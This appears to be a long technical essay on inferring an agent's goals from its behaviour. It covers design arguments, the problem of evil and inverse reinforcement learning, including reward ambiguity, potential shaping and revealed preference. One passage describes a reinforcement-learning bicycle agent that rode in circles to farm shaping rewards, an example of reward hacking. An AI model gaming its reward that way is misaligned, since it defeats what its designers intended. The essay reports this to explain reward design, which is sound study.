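Dawes applies this to the panda's thumb, a bony spur that the panda uses alongside its five ordinary digits to strip bamboo. Stephen Jay Gould argued that an intelligent designer wouldn't have built anything so makeshift. Sober objects that Gould can't know what God would want from a panda. Dawes thinks that once someone proposes a specific goal, such as making a panda that can strip bamboo, Gould can fairly point out that the thumb is an inefficient way to achieve it. Gould's argument needs a proposed goal like this, but he never gives one.

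An agent with unlimited time and effort loses nothing by using a clumsy method, so efficiency is an odd standard for judging its goals. Only a result that falls short of a goal can be evidence that such an agent doesn't have that goal. If the panda's thumb strips bamboo well enough, an omnipotent designer who wanted only that had no reason to avoid it. But Dawes's condition does rule out the goal of making a panda that strips bamboo as well as possible, if a better thumb is possible.

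### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a way to measure how strongly an outcome suggests that something aimed at it. We take all the possible outcomes and find the fraction that the supposed agent would like at least as much as the one that happened. Then:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 scores 10 bits. The smaller the fraction, the more surprising the outcome would be if nothing had aimed at it, so Yudkowsky treats a highly optimised outcome as strong evidence of an optimiser.

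A reader objected in the comments that this is only half of a likelihood ratio, which also requires the probability of the outcome if there was an optimiser. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. The objection is correct, and it matters most when the agent's power is unlimited, because such an agent would always achieve the maximum.

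Suppose a world has 20 yes-or-no features and an agent wants as many of them as possible to be "yes". A world with 19 is among the best 21 of 1,048,576 possible worlds, which scores 15.6 bits. That outcome is strong evidence for a capable but limited agent with that goal. It also rules out an unlimited agent with that goal, which would have got all 20.

To calculate the score, we have to know what the agent prefers. Yudkowsky asks how we know that a random-looking string of 30 coin tosses wasn't exactly what some mind wanted. He answers that supposing a mind makes our description longer, because we have to state what it wants and how powerful it is. The supposition is justified only if it simplifies describing or predicting our observations by more than it adds. If we don't know the mind's preferences, we have to use some of the evidence to infer them, and only the rest can support the hypothesis.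 Describing a mind that wants exactly these 30 tosses takes at least as long as writing down the tosses, so supposing one doesn't shorten the description.

### By-products and the need for a second world

Agents don't care about everything they cause. In Yudkowsky's example, someone sets a switch that decides whether the world survives, and this also releases a photon of waste heat. They care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon. An agent with unlimited power could control every photon but may have no reason to, so a feature of the outcome may be something the agent wanted or something it didn't care about.

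We can see how much this matters by going back to the invented world with 20 features. Suppose the agent's goal now specifies the values of k features, which the agent always gets right. It is indifferent to the other 20 − k, and these fall at random, like tosses of a fair coin. A world that fits the goal then has this probability:

P(world | goal) = 1 / 2²⁰⁻ᵏ

A world that doesn't fit the agent's goal has probability 0. For each of the 20 features, a goal can require "yes", require "no" or leave it open, so there are 3²⁰ possible goals, or about 3.5 billion. Only 2²⁰ of them, about a million, fit any particular world, so seeing one world rules out all but about 1 in 3,300 goals.

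The million or so that remain have very different likelihoods. A goal that specifies nothing gives the observed world a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. If it specifies 5 features, the figure is 1 in 32,768, and if it specifies all 20, the figure is 1. Likelihood alone therefore favours the tailor-made goal of having exactly this world. An observer who finds very specific goals less plausible might halve a goal's prior weight for every feature it specifies, which gives 1/2ᵏ. Multiplying the prior weight by the likelihood gives:

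1/2ᵏ × 1/2²⁰⁻ᵏ = 1/2²⁰

The k has cancelled out, so all the goals that fit are exactly tied, from complete indifference to wanting precisely this world.

This prior is less arbitrary than it may look, because it is equivalent to assuming that the agent has an even chance of caring about each feature and, if it cares, is equally likely to want either value. After seeing the world, the observer knows which value of a feature the agent wants if it cares about that feature, but the probability that it cares is still 1/2.

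Another prior could break the tie, but it would determine the answer before the observer saw the outcome. Each extra feature that a goal specifies doubles its likelihood, whichever feature it is, because a value the agent chose looks the same as one that arose by chance. If the prior probability of a goal falls by more than half for each extra feature, the observer will always favour complete indifference. If it falls by less than half, the observer will always favour a goal tailored to every feature of whatever world they observe.

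Now suppose the agent makes a second world with the same goal, and the features it doesn't care about fall at random again. If its goal specifies 5 features, those 5 have the same values in both worlds. About half of the other 15 will also match by luck. Say 7 match and 8 differ. The observer can now rule out every goal that specifies any of those 8, including the goal tailored to the first world. Goals that still fit have this weight:

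1/2ᵏ × 1/2²⁰⁻ᵏ × 1/2²⁰⁻ᵏ = 2ᵏ/2⁴⁰

This breaks the tie, because each extra feature now doubles a goal's weight. However, the goal with the most weight specifies all 12 matching features, including the 7 that match by luck. The observer needs more worlds to weed these out:

| Worlds seen | Probability that the agent cares about a feature that has always matched | Expected number of lucky matches among the other 15 |
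|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15 |
| 2 | 67% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 3.75 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.03 |

The worlds have to be independent. If the agent uses the first world as a template for the second, it copies the by-products too, and the second world adds no evidence about its goals. As Hume pointed out, we have no second universe to observe. Different planets or species aren't independent samples, because they all follow the same natural laws and a by-product of those laws would appear in all of them.

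### Packages, unfinished work and unknown goods

Even an agent with unlimited power can produce only possible outcomes, and some features of an outcome can't exist without others. For example, there can't be forgiveness unless someone has done wrong. An agent that wants forgiveness and an agent that wants both forgiveness and wrongdoing will therefore each produce both. Every world we observe is equally likely under either goal, so observing more worlds can't help us tell the goals apart, although it could with by-products.

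Mill's claim that an omnipotent being could have made its goals compatible applies to things linked by the laws of nature, such as the pain of surgery and the cure. Forgiveness logically requires a wrong to forgive, so the claim applies to it only if omnipotence includes the power to do the logically impossible. Mill does write of a being "not restricted by conditions of possibility", but Dawes limits God to logically possible options. On Dawes's view, an observer has to know which things logically require others before concluding that the agent wanted everything in the outcome.

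The observer may also see only part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* compares this to a novice watching a chess grandmaster. The novice knows that the grandmaster wants to win but can't see how each move helps, and some moves may even seem harmful. If an observer can see only 12 of the 20 features, every goal for those 12 comes in 3⁸ = 6,561 versions that differ only in what they require of the hidden 8. The visible part of the outcome is equally probable under all of them.

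An agent with limited power may have to go through bad stages to reach its goal, but an unlimited agent can skip any stage that the goal doesn't logically require. Mill makes this point against the idea that ages of suffering were necessary for human progress. He finds it strange to suppose that God couldn't make a Newton directly but could give primitive people the power to turn themselves into one. If an unlimited agent's work goes through a bad stage, the agent must want that stage, not mind it, or be unable to avoid it for logical reasons. The last explanation is sometimes plausible, since nobody can overcome a difficulty that doesn't exist.

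Finally, the observer's list of features may leave out something the agent cares about. If there is a 21st feature that nobody has thought of, and that feature logically requires some of the other 20, the agent's choices will look arbitrary or even cruel, however carefully the observer examines the 20.

### The problem of evil as an inference about goals

The problem of evil is an old debate about inferring an unlimited agent's goals from what it has produced. An all-powerful, all-knowing God would have known about every instance of suffering and could have prevented it. Many people conclude that such a God cannot also be perfectly good.

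Philo, the sceptic in Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, compares four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe: that they are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, a mixture of opposed good and malicious causes, or neither good nor malicious. Philo thinks that a world of mixed good and evil can't establish either of the first two, and that the steadiness of nature's laws counts against opposed causes. He therefore thinks it by far the most probable that the causes are neither good nor malicious. If he is right, the good and evil in the world are not evidence that its causes are benevolent or malicious.

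We can make his reasoning more precise with the 20-feature world. Suppose 11 of its features are good and 9 are bad. An unlimited agent that wanted only good features, or only bad ones, could not have produced this world, whereas a completely indifferent agent had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. This assumes that no good feature logically requires a bad one, since otherwise a good agent could also have produced a mixed world.

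Mill also rejects the idea of a conflict between opposed makers, because the same processes preserve and destroy. Oxidation causes decay, for example, but no animal could live for a minute without it. He doesn't conclude that the maker is indifferent, because he has given up the assumption of unlimited power. From most signs of design, he infers only that the maker wanted its creatures to last for a while. But pleasure seems to come from the normal working of the body, and pain usually from some outside interference, as if by accident. Mill therefore infers that the maker has some regard for its creatures' happiness but cares more about other things. If happiness was its only aim, he says, creation has so far been "an ignominious failure". He finds no evidence of justice in creation.

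Mill can treat pain as an accident only because the maker he describes has limited power. He suggests that a creature capable of pleasure may also have to be capable of pain, but admits that this doesn't excuse an omnipotent maker. In a passage quoted by The Spectator in October 1874, he says that if we aren't obliged to regard the animal world as the work of a demon, it is because its maker need not have infinite power. Animal suffering would therefore be much stronger evidence of malice in an unlimited maker than in a limited one. But an unlimited maker might also have allowed it out of indifference, as Philo proposes, and that seems a better explanation than a demon.

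Paul Draper developed Philo's suggestion into a likelihood argument in 1989. His hypothesis of indifference is roughly that life on earth, as we observe it, does not result from the actions of a benevolent or malevolent creator. He starts from the biological fact that pleasure reinforces behaviour that helps an organism and pain deters behaviour that harms it. If the hypothesis of indifference is true, we have no reason to expect pleasure and pain to do anything else. If God exists, we might expect them to serve moral or religious purposes too, with pleasure going to the virtuous and pain to the vicious. The *Index* to a series of posts on Draper's argument describes their distribution as showing "apparent moral randomness". Draper concludes that what we observe is much more probable under indifference than under theism.

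Draper's argument also weakens Mill's case for a partly benevolent maker. If pain serves to warn of damage, we should expect it to come from outside interference. Mill partly conceded this when he allowed that pleasure and pain might both exist only to keep creatures alive. The same facts count against malice, since a malicious creator would presumably have found more uses for pain. But Draper's hypothesis doesn't tell us what a creator does want, because it is true if there is no creator and also if there is one who cares only about black holes.

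A likelihood ratio alone doesn't settle the odds, and Alvin Plantinga replies that a theist could accept Draper's comparison and still rationally believe in God. Silver (2002) explains that this reply relies on religious experience as evidence, and argues that the reply fails. In *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, Howard-Snyder (1994) rejects Draper's arguments for the comparison itself. In *Defending the Hypothesis of Indifference*, Cotton (2023) defends Draper against Peter van Inwagen and William Alston.

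Van Inwagen objects that a good God might have had to accept a distribution of pleasure and pain like ours. Such a distribution may be necessary for the great goods that higher organisms make possible, and for avoiding a world whose laws are massively irregular. He doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that we can't reasonably dismiss it as improbable if God exists. In that case we don't know how probable the facts about pain are under theism, so we can't say that they are more probable under indifference. The argument from evil then lacks the same likelihood that the design argument lacked.

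### Sceptical theism and the evil god

Sceptical theists make this kind of ignorance their main defence against William Rowe's argument about a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Rowe can think of no good that would justify God in permitting the fawn's death, and infers that there probably isn't one. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that the inference is reasonable only if we would probably have noticed such a good had it existed. A doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and sees no germs can't conclude that it is clean, because it would look the same with germs on it. Wykstra thinks we understand God's plans about as well as an infant understands its parents' plans.

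If no good justifies the fawn's death, we are certain not to find one. If some good does justify it, there might be, to use an invented figure, a 95% chance that we can't understand that good and so don't find it. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so our failure to find a justifying good is almost no evidence that there isn't one. Michael Bergmann claims only that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, and the logical connections between them, are representative of all there are. He doesn't claim to know that such hidden goods exist.

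Rowe answers that loving parents stay with a child who needs painful surgery, explain what they can and offer comfort. A good God with hidden reasons would presumably do the same, so suffering without explanation or comfort is still evidence against such a God. Sceptical theists reply that God might have a hidden reason for the silence too. The reply is consistent, but someone who keeps giving it can no longer say what to expect of a good God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics may worry that adding such claims whenever theism meets a difficulty turns it into a "degenerating research program".

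Critics also argue that this doubt extends to our other beliefs. If God might have hidden reasons for permitting anything, he might have a hidden reason to deceive us about the age of the earth. Bergmann replies that we can know such things without first ruling out divine deception, much as we can trust our eyes without first proving them reliable. This reply is less convincing when God's word is the only evidence. Many religious people believe in an afterlife because they think God has revealed it, and if they can't rule out a hidden reason for deception, it is hard to see why they should trust the revelation. If so, an agent's own account of its goals would be no easier to interpret than the world it made.

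Sceptical theism therefore also makes it harder to find evidence of benevolence. If unknown goods might justify the evils we see, unknown evils might equally explain the goods we see. Bergmann's claim covers unknown evils as well as unknown goods.

Stephen Law uses this symmetry in *The Evil-God Challenge* (2010). He imagines a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and as malicious as possible. This god faces a problem of good, because the world contains a great deal of love, laughter and beauty that we would expect a malicious god to prevent. But its defenders can reverse the usual defences of a good God. They can say that free will lets people choose cruelty, which is worse than forcing it on them, and that love gives people something to lose. They can add that the evil god may have reasons beyond our understanding for allowing any goods that remain unexplained. Most people find this absurd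 and think the goods in the world are enough to refute an evil god, so Law asks why the evils aren't enough to refute a good one.

Law's challenge doesn't show that the two gods are equally probable. A theist might argue that perfect power implies perfect goodness, or that religious experience favours a good God, but these arguments rely on more than what the world contains. A theist might also agree with Mill that pleasure is more prominent than pain in the design of living things, which would favour a good god over an evil one. But a theist who explains pain by goods beyond our understanding can't easily count pleasure as evidence, since a defender of the evil god can explain pleasure in the same way. We can't tell from the outcome which god produced it if we allow both of them hidden reasons. Without hidden reasons, the outcome is strong evidence against both, and indifference explains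 it better than benevolence or malice.

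## How much of a perfect optimiser's reward function does its behaviour reveal?

An agent with unlimited power can produce its chosen outcome directly, so an observer sees only that outcome. A perfect optimiser with ordinary powers has to get there step by step, and since it never makes a mistake, every step is evidence about its goal. To find the limits of this evidence, we can assume the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and lacks only the reward function.

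The observer still can't work out the reward function. In an environment with three states and two actions in each, there are 2³ = 8 ways to assign an action to every state, so learning the whole policy gives the observer no more information than the answers to three yes-or-no questions. But there are infinitely many reward functions, so at least one of the eight policies must be optimal for infinitely many of them. The same argument applies to larger finite environments, which have more possible policies but still a finite number.

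### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Let Pₐ(s, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, γ the discount factor (between 0 and 1), π the agent's policy and R its reward function, which for now depends only on the state. The value of a state under the policy is the reward there plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × expected V(s′)

A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action gives the next state a higher expected value. The agent receives R(s) for the current state s whichever action it takes, so this immediate reward does not affect the comparison.

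Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses in mind for IRL: teaching skills to machines by demonstration, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. They begin by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh give, a reward function fits if and only if, for every action a:

(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

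This is the same comparison in matrix notation. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the agent's policy. Multiplying it by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if the agent follows its policy, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the expected value if it takes action a instead.

We can work this out for the invented river environment. Let the rewards be n on the near bank with no bridge, b on the near bank with a bridge, and f on the far bank. In each state the agent can stay put or move on, which means building, crossing or walking back. The observer learns that its policy is to build, cross and then stay on the far bank. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

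- far bank: f + 0.9f + 0.81f + … = 10f
- near bank with a bridge: b + 0.9 × 10f = b + 9f
- near bank with no bridge: n + 0.9 × (b + 9f) = n + 0.9b + 8.1f

Crossing is optimal if 10f ≥ b + 9f, which simplifies to f ≥ b. Staying on the far bank is optimal under the same condition. Building is optimal if b + 9f ≥ n + 0.9b + 8.1f, which simplifies to n ≤ 0.1b + 0.9f. So an observer who sees a perfect optimiser's complete policy learns only that these two inequalities hold. If each reward could be anything from 0 to 1, they would rule out about 68% of the possible combinations.

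The crosser's rewards, written in the order n, b, f, are (0, 0, 1), and the decorator's are (0, 1, 1). Both satisfy the two inequalities. So do (0.8, 0, 1), which might belong to an agent that likes the untouched riverbank, and (0, −5, 1), which might belong to one that dislikes bridges but tolerates seeing one briefly to reach the other side. Because the inequalities are linear, any average of two reward functions that satisfy them also satisfies them.

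Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. The standard version, as Amin and Singh describe it, also penalises large rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. If the rewards at the river must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, this rule always picks the crosser's reward function, even if the agent is a decorator or a nature lover. The rule therefore works like a prior, and it is only as good as the assumption that agents tend to have simple and strong preferences.

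Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The observer knew the agent's whole policy in a single maze. They tried 1,300 versions, varying the maze and the size of the penalty, and in every version the estimate for at least one square was wrong by more than 5. An observer who ignored the behaviour and guessed 5 for every square would have had a smaller maximum error, though this guess would be useless for working out which squares the agent prefers.

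### Different numbers and different goals

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because it concerns only the units and zero point of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 3 multiplies the value of every policy by 3, and adding 1 to the reward for every state adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They prove that reward functions that differ in any other way have different optimal policies in at least one possible environment.

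Amin and Singh also count constant rewards as a representational problem. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere is indifferent between actions, so every policy is optimal for it, including the one the observer sees. No series of experiments can rule out such an agent, since it might happen to behave each time as if it had a goal. They therefore require an IRL method to find the right reward function only when the agent isn't indifferent.

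The indifferent agent is less worrying once we consider how likely it is to produce the observed behaviour. If it chooses its policy at random, it has a 1 in 8 chance of matching the crosser's policy at the river. In a maze of 100 squares with five actions available in each, its chance of matching any particular policy is about 1 in 10⁷⁰. An observer who sees an agent head for the same square from everywhere in the maze can be confident that it isn't choosing at random, even though a constant reward is also consistent with that behaviour.

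Likelihoods don't help with what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, which occurs when two reward functions that represent different goals both make the observed policy optimal in the environment where the observer saw it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the route to x. The observer would need to see the agent in a maze with different walls to find out which. Similarly, the crosser, the nature lover and the bridge hater each have only one optimal policy at the river, the same for all three. The observed policy has a likelihood of 1 for each of them, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1, however long the observer watches.

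### Potential shaping

Rewards can also depend on the state an agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. This allows for goals such as being paid for a delivery, but it also creates another kind of ambiguity, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They wanted to help machines learn faster by giving them extra rewards along the way, and to find out which extra rewards would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

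Their answer is to give each state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and to add the following to the reward for each step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. To see why it leaves behaviour unchanged, we can add up the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

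The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the path starts, so every path from s₀ gains or loses the same amount and the best path doesn't change.

In a made-up example, an agent walks from a start state through a middle state to an end state, with a discount factor of 0.9. The middle state has a potential of 5 and the other two have a potential of 0. The step into the middle state adds a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the step out of it adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, and the two sum to zero. The agent therefore behaves exactly as before, even though the first addition appears to reward it for visiting the middle state.

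The agent gains an extra 4.5 and then loses 5 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel out, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid this sequence. It also gains nothing by staying in the middle state to avoid the loss of 5, because each step there adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. If it stays forever, these losses total 4.5 after discounting, which again cancels the initial gain.

An extra reward can change an agent's behaviour if the agent keeps it after returning to where it started. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, describes a simulated bicycle that loses 1 for each step and gets 100 for reaching its goal, with no discounting. To help it learn, it also gets an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. But if the bicycle goes forward and then back, it earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, and repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Researchers training a bicycle-riding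 agent in 1998 ran into this problem when they rewarded it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also prove the converse: apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, giving every state a potential of −10 adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to every reward.

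Potential shaping leaves one number per state undetermined, since the agent would behave the same way if the middle state's potential were 5, 500 or −5. But the agent ranks all the paths from a given starting point in the same order with or without the extra rewards, so it seems wrong to call this ignorance of its goal. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 4.5 alone that the agent likes the middle state.

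However, the extra rewards cancel out for only one discount factor. An agent with the same shaped rewards but a discount factor of 0.8 would value the extra rewards at 4.5 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.5, so it would have a reason to visit the middle state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study one remedy, which is to observe behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

### Which reward functions can behaviour separate?

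*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains. It treats a source of data as a function f from a reward function to the data that an agent with that reward function would produce. Two reward functions belong to the same set if f returns the same data for both. Even unlimited data can identify only which set the agent's reward function belongs to.

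When the data are the agent's optimal policy, Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent sometimes takes each action tied for best. This gives the observer slightly more information than before. For example, the decorator would sometimes cross and sometimes stay, so the observer could distinguish it from a crosser. Each set then contains all the reward functions that have the same best actions in every state.

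Their theorem amounts to a recipe for constructing every member of the set. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its value. Then let the expected reward for taking action a in state s be:

Ψ(s) − γ × expected Ψ(s′) − gap(s, a)

The gap is 0 for each action the agent takes and can be any positive number for each action it avoids. Any choice of values and gaps that follows these rules gives a reward function that fits the policy, and every reward function that fits can be written this way. Potential shaping changes the values but not the gaps.

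The recipe shows that the policy reveals little about the rewards. The river example has three states with two actions each, so there are six expected rewards to find. The recipe has six adjustable numbers, three values and three gaps. For a policy of always building, crossing and staying on the far bank, the only restriction is that the three gaps are positive. The observer knows that the agent prefers building to waiting, but not by how much, because a perfect optimiser avoids a small loss as reliably as a large one. By waiting one step before building, the crosser would lose 0.81 in value and the nature lover only 0.09.

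Skalse and colleagues compare optimal behaviour with other kinds of data, such as a person's comparisons between pairs of trajectories. An optimal agent's trajectories leave its reward function more ambiguous than almost all the alternatives do. An observer who sees only these trajectories knows even less than one who knows the whole policy, because they can infer only that the rewards in states the agent never visits were too low to make going there worthwhile.

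### When ambiguity matters

Whether the remaining ambiguity does any harm depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse and colleagues give a precise test for this. Let g be a function that takes a reward function and returns the answer to the observer's question. The ambiguity in the data f is harmless for that question if, for every pair of reward functions:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

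The data can answer a question about the agent only if all the reward functions it can't separate give the same answer. They do when the question is which policy is best in the environment where the observer saw the agent, because they all have the same best actions there. An engineer who wants a machine to copy an expert at the same task therefore doesn't need to know which reward function is the true one.

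Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more interested in finding out what a person really wants. They conclude that ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the inferred reward function in the environment where they learned it, but that the function is not guaranteed to work in a new one. This holds for optimal agents and for the two standard models of agents that choose with some randomness.

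The river example shows how this can go wrong. Building the bridge and then crossing it is optimal under all four reward functions below. The last column gives each agent's best behaviour if someone closes the far bank, so that it can build the bridge but not cross it.

| Agent | Near bank, no bridge | Near bank, bridge | Far bank | If the far bank is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosser | 0 | 0 | 1 | Building and waiting are equally good |
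| Decorator | 0 | 1 | 1 | Builds |
| Nature lover | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | Doesn't build |
| Bridge hater | 0 | −5 | 1 | Doesn't build |

An observer who had settled on the wrong reward function would have predicted the agent's behaviour perfectly until the far bank closed. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about carrying a reward function over to a new task: a modeller is unlikely to choose well from a large set of plausible but vastly different reward functions.

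Closing a riverbank is a large change, but Skalse and colleagues prove that a tiny change can also make agents that behaved the same behave differently, when rewards depend on the state an action leads to. In an invented example, an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 1 either way. The other gets 101 for reaching A and −99 for reaching B, which also averages 1. Both value the action equally, so their behaviour is the same. If the probability of reaching A rises to 0.6, the first agent's average is still 1, but the second agent's becomes 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21.

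More extreme rewards could give any average we like in the new environment while still averaging 1 in the old one. So if an action's results have changed even slightly, the observer can't put any limit on the agent's expected reward for that action in the new environment. This is true even if the observer knows exactly how much the agent values each action in the old environment, which is far more than its behaviour reveals.

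Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the state an action leads to. If rewards depend only on the present state and the action, this ambiguity disappears. An observer might also think it unlikely in advance that an agent's rewards would balance as neatly as 101 and −99. But such rewards aren't absurd, because a gambler who stakes 100 on a fair coin has similar ones.

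The observer also needs accurate knowledge of the environment. Skalse and Abate find that even a small mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. In the river example, an observer who believed the discount factor was 0.7 instead of 0.9 would calculate that building is optimal only if n ≤ 0.3b + 0.7f. They would then rule out the nature lover, whose reward for the untouched bank is 0.8, even if the nature lover was building the bridge.

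## How do an agent's limits and errors reveal its goals?

The crosser, the nature lover and the bridge hater all had the same optimal policy at the river, so an observer couldn't tell them apart if they optimised perfectly. An agent's goals can be easier to identify when it has fewer options or worse judgement. If a shopper with £10 buys a book instead of lunch, she shows that she wanted the book more. If she could afford everything, she might buy both, and we couldn't tell which she wanted more.

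### Choices under a budget

Paul Samuelson turned this idea into a method in 1938, and economists now call it revealed preference. They take a purchase as evidence that the buyer prefers what she bought to everything else she could have afforded. They can't tell from one purchase how she ranks the things she couldn't afford, so they look at her choices under several budgets.

In an invented example, a builder has 12 days at each of two sites and can make footbridges and carvings. At the first site, a bridge takes 3 days and a carving takes 1. The builder makes 3 bridges and 3 carvings, although it could have made 12 carvings. At the second site, a bridge takes 1 day and a carving takes 3. The builder makes 6 bridges and 2 carvings, although it could have made 3 of each again. So it prefers 6 bridges and 2 carvings to 3 of each, and 3 of each to 12 carvings. We can conclude that it prefers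 6 bridges and 2 carvings to 12 carvings, even though it couldn't choose between them at either site.

Choices under different budgets can also show that an agent has no stable goal. Suppose the builder had made 3 carvings and 3 bridges at the first site, but 4 carvings and no bridges at the second, when both options were available at both sites. No strict ranking fits both choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases contains no such contradictions, even through a chain of purchases, then at least one utility function that always values having more fits the whole record. Usually many do, so we can only partially identify the goal.

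*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes revealed preference theory as similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists also want to know an agent's goal so that they can predict its behaviour under new conditions. To predict the effect of a tax on financial transactions, for example, they need to know how much investors value trading, not only how they trade now.

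### Ranking ten outcomes

An agent can rank ten possible outcomes, without ties, in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. If an observer considers all these rankings equally likely, identifying the agent's ranking takes log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of possibilities.

If the agent can choose any of the ten, its choice shows which outcome it ranks first. That supplies log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits and leaves 362,880 rankings. Watching a perfect optimiser make the same free choice a thousand more times adds nothing. But if someone removes the chosen outcome each time and lets the agent choose again from the rest, nine choices reveal the whole ranking:

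| Choices seen | Possible rankings left | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,628,800 | 0 |
| 1 | 362,880 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 5,040 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 120 | 14.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 21.8 |

An observer or a shortage could remove some of a limited agent's options, but an agent with unlimited power could undo any such restriction. Suppose someone forbids it to take its favourite outcome, and it settles for its second favourite. If its power is unlimited, it must prefer obeying and getting the second to disobeying and getting the first. It is still choosing freely, but from a longer list of outcomes that include whether it obeyed, and its choice shows only which of these it ranks first.

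Logic still restricts an agent with unbounded capabilities. It can't both build a bridge and leave the river untouched, so it has to give up one of them. But logical limits never change, so an observer can't compare the agent's choices under different limits.

Not knowing the upper limit of an agent's abilities is less of a problem, because comparing two options requires only a lower limit. If an agent builds a plank bridge, an observer who knows it could have built a rope bridge can conclude that it prefers the plank bridge, without knowing what else it could have built. The comparison doesn't explain why the agent prefers planks, though. The observer also can't be sure of having removed an option, since closing a road doesn't stop an agent that can fly from reaching its destination.

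### What mistakes show

A ranking says nothing about how much more an agent likes one outcome than another, but its mistakes can. A noisily rational agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The number β is the agent's precision. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to perfect optimisation. If we divide the probability of option a by that of option b and take the natural logarithm, we get:

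value of a − value of b = ln[P(a) / P(b)] / β

Suppose a is worth 1 more than b and the agent's precision is 1. It then chooses a about 73% of the time and b about 27%. If a were worth 2 more, it would choose b only 12% of the time. The more precise the agent is, the harder it becomes to tell these two cases apart:

| Precision | How often it chooses b if a is worth 1 more | How often it chooses b if a is worth 2 more |
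|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| Perfect optimisation | Never | Never |

At precision 1, about 50 choices would usually be enough to tell which column is right. At precision 10, an observer might well see 1,000 choices without a mistake. They could then be about 95% confident that the difference in value is more than 0.58, but they couldn't tell whether it was 0.6 or 600. They also have to know the precision, because the odds of each choice depend only on the precision multiplied by that difference. With a perfect optimiser, even unlimited data about such choices would show only which option it prefers.

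Errors can also make up for a lack of restrictions. Suppose the values of the ten outcomes fall in steps of 1, and an agent with precision 1 repeatedly chooses freely among them. It takes its favourite about 63% of the time, its second favourite 23% and its third 9%, and it takes the worst outcome about once in 12,800 choices. An observer who saw enough choices could work out the full ranking and the size of every gap. Unlimited power therefore doesn't hide an agent's goal if the agent is noisy and keeps choosing.

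With unlimited data, the noise in a noisily rational agent's choices never makes its reward function more ambiguous. This follows from a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which shows that if an observer can work out one kind of data from another, the first leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous as the second. A noisily rational agent most often takes the actions a perfect optimiser would take, so an observer who knows the noisy policy can work out the perfect one. The observer can't work out the noisy policy from the perfect one, because the perfect policy doesn't show how often a noisy agent would make each mistake.

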